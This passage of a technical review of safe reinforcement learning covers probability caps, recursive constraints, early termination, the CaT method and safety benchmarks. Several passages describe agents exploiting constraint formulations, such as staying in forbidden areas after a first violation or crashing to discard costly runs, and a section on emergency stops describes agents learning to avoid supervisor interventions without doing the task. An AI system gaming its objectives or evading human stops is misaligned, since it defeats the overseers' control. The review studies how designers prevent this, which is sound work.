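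$$J_N = \ell_N - \lambda b_N, \qquad J_k = \min_{\text{actions}} \left\{ \ell_k + \mathbb{E}\left[J_{k+1}\right] \right\}.$$

The agent in effect receives a bonus of $\lambda$ at the end if $b$ is still 1. After a violation, $b$ stays 0, so the agent can no longer earn the bonus. From then on it only minimizes its ordinary costs, and it will avoid a second violation only if doing so lowers those costs.

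Suppose a robot makes a 10-step trip beside an area reserved for pedestrians, and each step inside the area saves it 0.1 units of energy. In 5% of runs, someone bumps it into the area at step 1. The designer has capped the probability of ever entering the area at 5%, so these accidents use up the whole allowance and the robot must stay out in all other runs. After a bump, it can leave at once or stay for the other nine steps and save another 0.9 units. The run counts as one failure either way, so the best policy is to stay.

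An expected-cost constraint counts every step. The expected number of violations per run is $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ if the robot leaves at once and $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ if it stays, so a limit of 0.05 forces it to leave. The constraint still limits only an average. If the designer had set the limit at 0.5, perhaps because the accidents were hard to predict, the robot could stay.

The probability cap also gives the robot a reason to concentrate its violations in a few runs. If the cap were 6%, the robot could enter the area deliberately in 1% of runs. In those runs it would spend the whole trip there, because only the first of its ten violations would add to the failure probability.

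An agent can exploit a broken limit only if it can tell that the limit is broken. Schmid and colleagues (2023) show that the best policy depends on $b$ as well as the current state, so a designer might try to hide $b$ from the agent, which would partly help. A robot that had left the pedestrian area could no longer tell that it had been inside, so it would have to stay out as carefully as before. But a robot still inside the area can tell from its position that it has broken the rule.

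The same reasoning applies to dead ends, where the agent can no longer earn the bonus. Under a cap, a car that is certain to hit a pedestrian has no reason to brake if its reward depends only on progress along the road.

### Renewing the limit at every step

Ho and colleagues' remedy for self-destruction is to apply the limit again at every point in a run. Their rover works on a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent has to act on probabilities because it can't observe the state directly. Let $h_t$ be the history of what the agent has done and observed up to step $t$, $W(h_t)$ the expected cost of what it has done so far, $V_C$ the expected cost still to come, and $\hat c$ the limit. In a recursively constrained POMDP, the policy has to satisfy

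$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_C \le \hat c$$

after every history that could occur, and not just at the start. In the cave, the expected cost of entering tunnel A after a rocky reading is 8, which is above 5, so the rover has to turn to tunnel B. After a clear reading it is 2, so the rover may go in. It will still hit rocks in one out of five such cases and pay 10. The rule therefore allows bad luck, but the rover can no longer count on good luck in other runs to justify a choice that looks bad now.

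Ho and colleagues prove that such a problem always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, as long as at least one policy can meet the limits. Banning randomisation without renewing the limits would not be enough, because the rover that always enters tunnel A doesn't randomise either. They also wrote a planner called ARCS for these problems, and its policies never broke the limit in their tests. The table compares ARCS with CGCP. RockSample is a standard test problem in which a rover decides which rocks to sample, and Constrained Tiger is a version of a well-known puzzle about choosing between two doors.

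| Problem | CGCP: runs over the limit | CGCP: reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Constrained Tiger | 75% | −1.69 | −5.75 |
| RockSample, small | 51% | 10.43 | 6.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 41% | 11.98 | 11.77 |
| RockSample, large | 36% | 10.78 | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 1.03 |

The loss of reward ranges from 2% on the medium RockSample problem to almost 40% on the large one. Some of this loss comes from the planner rather than the stricter rule. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, high enough to restrict nothing, ARCS still guaranteed a reward of only −1.4 on Constrained Tiger, compared with 1.90 for CGCP. The effect of renewed limits is clearest in the simplified cave, where ARCS found the best policy the rule allows and earned 17% less.

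Renewed limits can be much stricter if the agent can see whether it has failed. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 0.1 and incurs a cost of 1 when it lies at the foot of the stairs. At the start, the short route has an expected cost of 0.1, which is within the limit. But in the 10% of runs in which the robot falls, its cost so far is 1, which breaks the limit. The rule therefore forbids the short route, and the 10% cap becomes a ban on any risk. The designer can avoid this by assigning a cost of 0.1 to the step past the stairs, whether or not the robot falls. The limit then applies to the risk the robot takes rather than to the accidents that follow, and the robot may take the short route because it costs 0.1 in every run.

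Ayton and Williams also check histories one at a time, but mainly for speed. Under a cap, taking less risk in one branch of a plan allows more in another, so all the branches are linked and large problems are slow to solve. Their algorithm, Vulcan, checks a condition on each history separately. If every safe history passes, the policy meets the cap. Some policies that meet the cap don't pass, so Vulcan may miss the best one. On problems small enough for them to compute the best policy, Vulcan earned a few percent less reward than that policy on average and ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that examine every state.

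Vulcan also allows the cap to rise with the plan's expected reward. Ayton and Williams give the example of an underwater vehicle that collects samples in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. Under a high fixed cap, the vehicle would go close to obstacles even for slightly more valuable samples. With a cap that depends on the reward, it would take the extra risk only if the samples were valuable enough.

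### Choosing the least unsafe action

A rule that must hold after every history also has to cover histories in which no action is safe enough, and a standard cap leads to poor behaviour there. Schmid and colleagues (2023) note that if all the safe actions do poorly on the task objective, the best policy may be to take an action that will probably violate safety.

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, want an agent to keep trying to avoid failure, however poor its chances. In every state, it should take the best-performing action whose failure probability is below the cap. If there is no such action, it should ignore performance and take the one with the lowest failure probability.

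Such a policy is surprisingly hard to learn, because the risk of an action depends on what the agent does next. Lee and colleagues show this with two positions in a row, between a failure state on the left and a goal on the right. In the first position, the agent can head left or right, and it moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time. From the second, it reaches the goal 30% of the time and otherwise slips back to the first. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so heading left and failing is the quickest and most attractive way to finish. The cap on the probability of failure is 85%.

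An agent that always heads right fails 59% of the time. It estimates that heading left once, and right from then on, would lead to failure 82% of the time. That is below the cap, so it switches to always heading left. But an agent that always heads left fails 89% of the time, which is above the cap, so it switches back. The same estimate then leads it to head left again, and it keeps switching forever.

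The remedy is to make the agent permanently rule out heading left once that action has broken the cap. But if the early estimates are wrong, the agent could permanently reject a good action. Lee and colleagues therefore have the agent first check the chance of failing within one step, which doesn't depend on its later choices, then within two steps, and so on up to a fixed horizon. The agent may use only actions that pass every check.

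The experiment used a grid with a cliff, where the agent moved in a random direction half of the time. With caps in a wide range around 80%, a simple learning method kept changing its policy and often rated unsafe policies as safe. The recursive method settled on one policy and kept to the cap. It tends to overestimate risk, so it may reject acceptable actions. It also needs a model of the environment, and one small grid is weak evidence that it would work on a real robot.

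In Lee and colleagues' problem, failure ends the episode, so their rule covers bad positions before a failure but not behaviour after one. A designer could extend it by having the agent choose the action with the fewest expected further violations after a failure. Ganai and colleagues' RESPO similarly minimises future violations in states where the agent can't avoid them.

### Counting only the cost of safe runs

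Renewed limits still let an agent benefit from a low-cost failure. Schmid and colleagues (2026) try to remove this benefit by changing what the agent minimises. They argue that nobody cares how much battery power a quadcopter used before it crashed, so the agent should minimise only the cost of successful runs.

They warn, however, against ignoring the cost of every failed run. Suppose half of a robot's deliveries cost 5 and the other half, on days when the lift is broken, cost 25. The designer requires a success rate of 50%. If the robot makes all the deliveries, its average cost is 15. If it drives down the stairs whenever the lift is broken, the high-cost deliveries become failures and their cost is no longer counted, so the average across all runs falls to 2.5. This would give the robot a strong incentive to turn high-cost runs into unsafe ones.

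Their solution is to let the optimiser discard any run, including a safe one. A discarded run adds nothing to the cost but doesn't count towards the required success rate. The robot can then discard the high-cost deliveries without crashing, because the low-cost ones already meet the 50% requirement. This removes the reason to crash but doesn't give the robot a reason to avoid crashing, so Schmid and colleagues add a second step that picks the safest of the equally good policies. In their one-step example, this step selects the policy that always tries, which succeeds 50% of the time instead of 25%.

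They compared the new objective with the standard one in their navigation experiment, again requiring a 60% success rate. The average costs were as follows.

| Layout | Standard: failed runs | Standard: safe runs | New: failed runs | New: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
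| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

Under the new objective, the robot no longer gave up near the start, and the cost of its safe runs fell by 1% to 24%. In the layout with a slit in the forbidden area, it could take a short but risky route through the slit, which is how many people would expect a robot to use its risk allowance. The average cost over all runs, safe and failed, rose by 1% to 27% because failed attempts now used much more energy.

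Schmid and colleagues count both entering the forbidden area and not arriving as failures, but entering the area can be worse. Under the standard objective, most failed robots stayed near the start, while under the new one they failed during risky manoeuvres along the edge of the forbidden area. If that area contained people, the robot that stayed near the start would be safer. In that case, a designer should set separate limits for collisions and missed deliveries, so that the robot can't trade one for the other.

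The new objective also requires more computation, because the agent has to keep track of the cost accumulated so far in each run. In these experiments, this multiplied the number of states by 225. Planning took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of $\lambda$ tested. Training with reinforcement learning instead took between about 90 minutes and more than two hours, and its safe runs had higher costs than the planner's in three of the four layouts. In the layout with a slit, the learned policy never used it.

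This remedy doesn't improve behaviour after a failure either. The optimiser discards every failed run, so further violations and costs make no difference. The agent no longer gains anything by exploiting a broken limit, but all its actions after a failure are equally good, as they are in an absorbing state.

### When the trade is acceptable

All of this behaviour can be defended as a correct answer to the problem the designer posed. Ho and colleagues call self-destruction "mathematically correct", since the rover keeps its expected cost within the limit. They stress that the behaviour comes from the formulation and not from a flaw in the algorithms. A better algorithm would find the self-destructive policy more reliably.

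Whether that policy is also sensible depends on whether good runs can make up for bad ones. They can if the limit is on the average energy use of a fleet or the average length of a conversation, because a saving in one run offsets an equal excess in another. But the damage to a single rover's wheels isn't reduced by the damage it would have avoided if the sensor had given a different reading.

Accepting some risk can greatly reduce cost. In one experiment by Schmid and colleagues (2024), a simulated vehicle had to stay inside a safe area for 15 steps. The safest policy succeeded 94.7% of the time at a cost of 11.87, while the best policy with a required success rate of 90% had a cost of 3.63. Forbidding every deliberate risk would give up most of this reduction. However, these figures come from a simplified grid model. In a more realistic simulation, the policy with the 90% requirement was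 safe only 86% of the time.

Schmid and colleagues (2026) consider the standard approach reasonable if violations are reversible. Their example is a building that should stay at 23°C in summer. If it reaches 26°C for a while, nobody is seriously harmed, and the controller can cool it down again. They contrast this with an airline that plans its routes to save fuel, where it makes no sense to count the fuel saved by a plane that crashes.

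Even in the building, the designer has to decide whether to count days or hours. Suppose the temperature may exceed a set maximum on at most 5% of days. If it does so at nine in the morning, that day is already a failure, and a controller that minimises energy use could switch off the cooling until midnight. A limit on the expected number of hours above the maximum would favour turning the cooling back on, because each further hour would count.

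## Should training episodes end at failure?

A designer has to decide whether to reset the simulator after a failure and whether to count reward that comes after the failure. The first decision determines what the agent experiences, and the second determines what it is trained to maximize. A termination resets the simulator and stops counting reward, whereas a truncation only resets the simulator. A program can also stop counting reward while the simulation continues.

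### The case for ending

If an untrained walking robot falls one second into a 20-second episode and the simulation continues, 95% of the data show it struggling on the floor. Its neural network then uses most of its capacity on states that a good walker would never enter. Resetting at each fall gives the robot 20 attempts at walking in the same time. Ending episodes at a fall has therefore long been common practice in simulated locomotion and character animation.

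Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turned the habit of ending episodes at failure into a general method for constrained problems. They compare it to how people stop when they run into danger and rarely practise behaving safely in it. In their view, an agent doesn't need to learn how to carry on after violating a constraint, because an ideal policy never violates one.

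They start from a constrained MDP without randomness, in which the total cost of an $H$-step episode must not exceed a limit $C$. They add an absorbing state and keep a running total $b$ of the cost so far. While $b$ is within the limit, nothing changes. Once $b$ exceeds it, the agent moves to the absorbing state and receives a termination reward $r_e$:

$$r'(s,b,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } b \le C \\ r_e & \text{if } b > C.\end{cases}$$

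This early-terminated MDP has no constraint, so any standard algorithm can work on it. Sun and colleagues prove that it has the same best policy as the constrained problem if $r_e$ is low enough. A policy that stays within the limit never triggers the termination, so it earns the same in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit earns its rewards up to that point plus $r_e$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 100 steps, a policy that breaks the limit can collect at most 100 before termination, so any $r_e$ below $-100$ is enough.

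The termination reward is a failure penalty under another name, so when outcomes are random it can't produce every trade-off that a cap allows.

The method can also reduce the amount of learning required. Suppose that costs come only from entering a set of forbidden states $\mathcal{S}_c$, and that an agent that enters this set cannot leave it. Ending the episode merges all the forbidden states into one, so the agent has to learn about $|\mathcal{S}| - |\mathcal{S}_c| + 1$ states instead of $|\mathcal{S}|$. Sun and colleagues measure the benefit by regret, the total reward that an algorithm loses while it is still learning. Without randomness, the worst-case regret of the best algorithm grows in proportion to the number of states. They conclude that learning in the original problem has a worst-case regret at least

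$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{|\mathcal{S}| - |\mathcal{S}_c| + 1}$$

times as high as learning with early termination. With 100 states, of which 40 are forbidden, the ratio is $100/61 \approx 1.64$. With 90 forbidden states it is about 9.1.

The ratio doesn't include the further saving from terminated episodes being shorter. It also can't be used to predict the saving on a particular task, because the worst case that Sun and colleagues use for the original problem has a constraint so loose that every policy is allowed, whereas forbidding 40 states rules some policies out.

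Their experiments with three simulated walking robots (Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid) are more persuasive. They removed the alive bonus during training to compare rewards fairly, then trained two algorithms with and without early termination. Both algorithms learned to move forward only when a fall ended the episode. The best policy in these tasks never falls, so ending the episode at a fall doesn't exclude any behavior that policy requires.

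### What the agent never sees

An agent whose episodes end at every mistake sees only a small part of its environment. Sun and colleagues show this with a maze in which the agent starts at the centre, surrounded by strips of lava. An agent that moves at random and can cross the lava visits states throughout the maze. If the lava ends the episode, the agent rarely gets far from where it started, and its policy has to generalise from the few states it has visited to the rest of the maze.

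Sun and colleagues try to fix this by giving the agent a memory. A recurrent neural network summarises the last few steps, and both the policy and the value function use the summary as an extra input. The idea comes from research on agents that adapt to new tasks, and Sun and colleagues treat each starting position as if it were a new task.

The maze is 16 units wide and an episode lasts 32 steps. The agent earns 30 for each step at the goal and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. The agent with memory succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs on an easy version of the maze and 8 out of 10 on a hard one. TD3, the standard algorithm it builds on, succeeded in 2 out of 10 on each. Constrained policy optimization succeeded in 4 runs on the easy version and none on the hard one, and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier succeeded in 3 on the easy version and 1 on the hard one.

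The maze also shows that a termination reward can be low enough to keep the best policy out of the lava but too high to deter an agent that is still learning. In theory $r_e = 0$ is sufficient, because an agent at the goal earns far more than one that has ended its episode. But an agent that hasn't found the goal yet loses 3.2 by wandering for all 32 steps and less by walking into the nearest lava, so it gets more reward from the lava unless the designer makes $r_e$ clearly negative.

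Some tasks allow a certain number of violations per episode, such as 25 or 50. Sun and colleagues instead ended each episode at the first violation. In a driving task, this stricter rule led to fewer violations and higher reward than letting the agent track its remaining allowance. They acknowledge that the rule fails in tasks that no policy can complete without some violations.

Even with a memory, the agent never sees what happens after a failure. If a walking robot will need to get up after a fall, its designers have to train that separately, usually in episodes that start from fallen poses.

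### Ending with a probability

Termination becomes a problem when a robot has many limits and constantly breaks some of them before it is trained. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits, including limits on the torque, speed and acceleration of each joint, on collisions, and on the force of each footstep. Even if an untrained robot stayed within each of 60 limits 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would stay within all of them on only 4.6% of time steps. Its chance of getting through ten time steps in a row without breaking a limit would be less than one in a trillion.

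In a simulated test on flat ground, a version of early termination that cut off all later reward after any constraint violation earned zero reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the robot always violated a constraint at the start of training, so it never received useful feedback. The test did not evaluate Sun and colleagues' full method, because the early-termination version was a modification of CaT, and Sun and colleagues had relied on their memory networks to make early termination work.

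CaT, short for "Constraints as Terminations", is a compromise in which a violation ends the episode only with some probability, which grows with the size of the violation. Let $c_i^+$ be the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit. The designer chooses a maximum probability $p_i^{\max}$ for each limit. The probability of termination at each step is then

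$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\, \min\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right).$$

The program multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by $1-\delta$ and lets the simulation continue. On average, this has the same effect as ending the episode and resetting the robot with probability $\delta$. Rewards must never be negative, because the robot would benefit from shrinking negative ones.

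Suppose a joint may apply at most 3 newton metres of torque, the largest recent violations exceeded this limit by about 2, and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. A robot that applies 3.5 exceeds the limit by a quarter as much, so its termination probability is $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$ and it loses about 6% of its future reward. After one second (50 steps) at this torque, only $0.9375^{50} \approx 4\%$ of its future reward remains. The robot can gain a lot by correcting the violation quickly, whereas strict termination would have removed all its future reward at the first step.

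For most limits, $p^{\max}$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot can explore at first but has to follow the limits more strictly later. At 0.05, the same second of excess torque would leave 53% of the future reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p^{\max}$ to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive force on the feet. A violation as large as the recent maximum then cuts off all later reward, so CaT treats events that could break the robot much as ordinary termination would.

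In the flat-ground test, CaT earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. An established constrained method, which Chane-Sane and colleagues reimplemented, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. They also tested CaT with a real Solo-12 robot on stairs, a slope and a platform almost as high as the robot. It succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A second version, which treated following the commanded speed as another constraint instead of a reward, succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

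Two later projects used the same idea. Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024), in *SoloParkour*, extended it to off-policy learning and trained Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl using images from a depth camera. The real robot cleared obstacles 1.5 times its own height. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, applied CaT to another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, and compared it with ordinary penalties for exceeding the same limits. Each policy's highest violation rate for any limit and joint was 0.5% with CaT, 1.9% with penalties and 53.4% with neither.

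The gap between CaT and penalties is less certain than it looks because Kordos and colleagues tried only three penalty weights, with three training runs each. Only one weight produced a stable gait, and a more careful search might have found a better one. CaT also has settings to choose, but it scales each violation by its recent maximum, so the designer doesn't have to weigh newton metres against metres per second.

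Designers also have to choose carefully what counts as a violation. CaT originally included limits on the robot's style of walking, such as how long each foot stays in the air and how level the body stays. When Chane-Sane and colleagues enforced these limits on every terrain instead of only on flat ground, success on the real obstacle course fell from 79% to 34%, because a robot can't keep its body level while climbing. Kordos and colleagues added similar rules to their own method and found that the robot could handle only easier terrain and used about 50% more energy to travel the same distance.

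### Short runs that count too much

Ending an episode at failure can also mislead an algorithm that doesn't account for the ending. Some agents learn to reach goals without a designed reward. After each run, the algorithm picks a state the agent later reached and treats it as the goal the agent had been pursuing. This step, called relabelling, turns almost every run into an example of success. In contrastive reinforcement learning, a network then learns to score an action high for states that followed it and low for states from other runs. To reach a new goal, the agent picks the action with the highest score for that goal.

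Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found that this method overrates actions that lead to failure. It chooses at random how many steps $h$ to look ahead, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$, so that later states count for less. If the run fails after $L$ more steps, only a share

$$1-\gamma^L$$

of these choices falls before the failure. The rest should count as reaching no goal at all. But the standard method picks only from states before the failure and gives them full weight, so a run that is about to end counts as much as one that continues for hundreds of steps.

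The method therefore overweights a run that fails after $L$ steps by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma^L)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 10.5 for a run that fails after 10 steps, 1.6 after 100 and 1.007 after 500. Early in training, when most runs are short, the agent mostly learns from runs that were about to fail, and it may then keep repeating them. Even an agent that gets past this stage may learn to reach goals in ways that lead to failure. In Li and colleagues' tests of the standard method, walking robots reached the goal and immediately fell over, and a four-legged one arrived so fast that it overshot into a wall.

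Their method, Safe-CRL, makes two corrections. During training, it multiplies the weight of each example by $1-\gamma^L$, which cancels the overweighting of short runs. The network's scores still describe only where the agent goes while it survives, however, and leave out how likely it is to survive. Li and colleagues call the missing number the survival mass, $Z(s,a)$. It is the probability that a randomly chosen future step comes before any failure. The true value of an action for a goal $g$ is

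$$Q_g(s,a) = Z(s,a) \times \bar\mu(g \mid s,a),$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the probability (or probability density) of being at the goal at such a step, given that the agent has survived until then. Safe-CRL trains a small second network to estimate $Z$ and adds $\log Z$ to the score when it chooses actions.

Suppose that, if the robot survives, a fast route gives it a 40% chance of being at the goal at a random future step, and a slow route gives it a 20% chance. The standard method ranks the fast route higher. But if the survival mass is 0.3 for the fast route and 0.9 for the slow one, multiplying each chance by its survival mass gives true values of 0.12 and 0.18, so the slow route is better.

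The second network learns only from whether and when each run failed. If a run reaches its time limit without failing, Safe-CRL counts it as having survived, even though it might have failed soon afterwards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the estimate of $Z$ too high.

The experiments compared Safe-CRL with the standard method on twelve simulated tasks, with five runs each. To make falls more common, the ten walking tasks used slippery ground and the humanoid robot had weakened motors. In all twelve tasks, Safe-CRL agents survived longer on average and spent more time at the goal, although the gain in time at the goal was small in three. The table gives examples, measured in steps out of 1,000 per episode.

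| Task | Standard: steps at goal | Safe-CRL: steps at goal | Standard: steps survived | Safe-CRL: steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Goal | 277 | 684 | 422 | 911 |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 | 371 | 300 | 768 |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 | 266 | 146 | 386 |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 | 474 | 112 | 647 |

The share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at least once rose in seven tasks and fell in five, all of them for the four-legged Ant. In Ant Big Maze, for example, it fell from 62% to 52%. Li and colleagues point out that the robot still spent much more time at the goal in most of these tasks. But a designer who only needs the robot to arrive once, even if it then falls over, might prefer the standard method for those tasks.

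Most of the improvement came from adding $\log Z$. In a separate test on Humanoid Goal with smaller networks, the standard method spent 14 steps at the goal. Reweighting the examples raised this to 28, adding $\log Z$ alone raised it to 289, and doing both raised it to 297. The results show that an algorithm may not learn that failure is bad, even if failure always ends the episode. They don't show whether Safe-CRL is the safest way to train such a robot, because Li and colleagues didn't compare it with constrained methods, which need a separate cost signal.

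### When a person stops the robot

An episode can also end because a supervisor presses an emergency stop. The robot hasn't necessarily failed at that moment, and events would have continued if nobody had intervened. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* studies how to improve an existing policy using only these stops. Its method, RIFT, gives the agent a reward of $-1$ for each stop and otherwise trains the new policy to stay close to the old one, which is already somewhat competent at the task.

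One experiment tested what happens if the program treats stops as terminations. The agent had to land a simulated spacecraft and received zero reward for a stop. It learned to avoid stops and its landing success rate collapsed, even though there was nothing to correct and its policy should not have changed.

The stop acted as a penalty because the agent lost all the reward it expected to collect afterwards. Suppose the agent values the next state at 50 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The learning targets for a step with no task reward are then as follows.

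| What happens | Stop penalty of 0 | Stop penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Stop, treated as termination | 0 | −1 |
| Stop, treated as truncation | 49.5 | 48.5 |

With truncation, the penalty for a stop is exactly what the designer specified. Termination adds another 49.5, an amount that nobody chose and that changes with the agent's value estimates. If those estimates were negative, termination would give the agent a reason to seek out stops. This is a second reason for RIFT to use truncation, besides the need to keep the task's dynamics unchanged.

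Truncation doesn't recover the experience the agent loses when the supervisor stops it. In the same paper's tests of RIFT, the agent still landed successfully 92% of the time when 80% of otherwise good runs contained a mistaken stop, but only 61% of the time when 99% did. Missed stops did less harm, because they weaken the signal without cutting off the data. The success rate was 95% even when the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop. Truncation also relies on an estimate of the next state's value, which may be poor if the supervisor always intervenes there and the agent never sees what follows.

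An agent can also avoid stops without doing the task. In another experiment, the supervisor stopped the spacecraft only when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground, while RIFT, which also learned from the old policy, landed. In all these experiments the supervisor was a program, and a person might react more slowly or change their standards over time.

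Some stops really do end the task, such as when a passenger loses patience with a self-driving car and gets out. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, treat these as true terminations, after which the agent earns nothing. They assume that the observer has a hidden cost for each of the agent's actions and becomes more likely to end the episode as the costs add up. At step $h$, the probability is

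$$\rho_h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_h - b)}},$$

where $b$ describes the observer's patience. With $b = 6$, a passenger with no complaints gets out with a probability of 0.25% per step. After 3 units of cost the probability is 4.7%, and after 6 units it is 50%. Costs can also be negative, so a smooth stretch of driving can make up for an earlier mistake.

The agent has to infer these costs from when the observer ends the episode. Each step without a stop is also evidence that the costs so far have been tolerable. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. The error shrinks slowly if the observer is almost certain to stop the agent or almost certain not to, because one more mistake then barely changes the probability of a stop.

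The practical algorithm from Tennenholtz and colleagues gives the agent an estimate of the total cost so far and puts less weight on future reward as the estimated probability of a stop rises. CaT reduces future reward similarly, but its designer sets the probabilities, whereas this agent learns them from an observer. Tennenholtz and colleagues report that the algorithm did better than direct penalties for stops in simple video games and a driving game. They also tested it on stops by real people.

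When a cost is uncertain, the algorithm uses the lowest of several estimates, so the agent tends to try unfamiliar actions. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is an annoyed passenger, but it would be dangerous if the observer were the last safeguard against a crash.

### Choosing an ending for each kind of failure

If a failure is physically final, as when a fall destroys a robot, the episode should end and no later reward should count. There is nothing more to learn from that state, and a value of zero is accurate for the task. The designer still has to add a penalty for damage that the task reward leaves out and check that the algorithm lowers the value of actions that lead to the failure, which standard contrastive learning does not do.

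Ending the episode at a fall also makes sense when teaching a robot to walk, even if the robot could get up, as long as another policy handles getting up. The walking policy then gets more practice at walking. A single policy that has to do both needs episodes that continue after a fall or start from fallen poses, and that count the reward earned afterwards. The same is true of Honda and colleagues' small racing car, which can usually drive on after a collision.

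When a robot briefly exceeds a torque or speed limit, the evidence favours reducing its future reward according to the size of the violation, as CaT does. Ending the episode at every violation failed completely with dozens of limits, and ignoring violations left the worst joint over its limit on about half of all steps. A graded penalty is less suitable for collisions with people, because the agent could make up for a light collision by earning more reward afterwards.

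Stops by a supervisor should usually count as truncations, with an explicit penalty if the designer wants the agent to avoid them. The exception is a stop that would also end the task in real life. If a supervisor halts the delivery robot near the stairs and then lets it continue, the program should still count the value of the delivery, but it should not if the customer cancels the order because the robot frightened someone.

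## How failure and recovery are measured

The choice of ending also affects how safe a finished policy appears to be. Researchers usually compare policies on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks, and these differ in when an episode ends and what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is one of the most widely used. It has 18 tasks with safety rules, in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding things like forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving obstacles. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it does something unsafe. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced these tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and ran every episode for 1,000 steps, however many violations occurred.

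### Scores for a finished policy

Average return measures how well an agent does its task. It doesn't measure safety unless the reward includes a failure penalty, and even then a low return may come from either failures or slow work.

Safety Gym therefore reports the average cost per episode separately. Researchers can only estimate this average from a finite number of test runs (*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The limit on this average varies between papers. Ray and colleagues allow an average cost of 25 per episode. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) allows 10 on tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym. Under either limit, a policy that does something unsafe in every episode can count as safe.

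The failure rate is the share of test episodes with at least one failure. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines an unsafe episode as one that contains an unsafe state. The failure rate is the natural measure for a cap on the probability of failure, but it counts a brief touch of a forbidden area the same as a whole episode spent there. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to 0 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reports a similar measure, the safety probability. A method needs a safety probability of only 50% to qualify for the best reward in the paper's results.

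Li and colleagues tested Safe-CRL by measuring survival time, but a robot that stands still can score perfectly, so a measure of success is also needed. They also measured time spent at the goal, which is hard to compare across tasks. In their Car Goal task, the goal moves as soon as the robot reaches it. One Safe-CRL agent survived for 556 steps per episode in that task but spent only 2.4 of them at the goal, whereas a robot with a fixed goal can stay there for hundreds of steps.

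Thananjeyan and colleagues combine success and safety in one number, which they calculate over all of training so far:

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}.$$

Thananjeyan and colleagues measure the ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to each count to avoid division by zero. An agent with 99 successes and no violations scores 100, and so does an agent with 999 successes and 9 violations. Whether 900 more successes justify breaking nine machines depends on the kind of machine. The first violation halves the ratio, while the hundredth lowers it by only about 1%. The researchers also publish the two counts separately, so readers can weigh them themselves.

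### Failures during training

Two agents can finish training equally safe after very different numbers of accidents. Ray and colleagues capture this difference with the cost rate, the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. With 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit of 25 per episode, an agent that meets the limit on average throughout training has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They count every unsafe step, including those within the limit, because each one carries a risk.

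Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, count only the excess. CRAX is a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, which makes it up to 200 times faster than older ones. With $C$ for the average cost per episode at a given point in training and $d$ for the limit, their measure is

$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d} \times \text{average over training of } \max(C - d,\, 0).$$

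An agent with a steady cost of 24 has a cost rate of 0.024 and a cumulative violation of 0. An agent that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has almost the same cost rate, 0.025, but a cumulative violation of 0.5. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate does not show this kind of instability. But the cumulative violation does not distinguish an agent with a steady cost of 24 from one that never does anything unsafe, since it is 0 for both.

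Tomilin and colleagues calculated the cumulative violation for four methods. On a task in which a humanoid must move forward without speeding, all four met the limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier. One of the three, P3O, had exceeded it on average by more than the limit itself. Neither measure includes accidents before the main training run, such as falls while training a recovery controller.

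### How the ending rule changes the scores

Several researchers have changed Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium tasks so that the episode ends at the first failure. Nangue Tasse and colleagues did this to test their learned penalty, and Li and colleagues did it with two navigation tasks. Scores on the changed tasks are not comparable with scores on the original ones.

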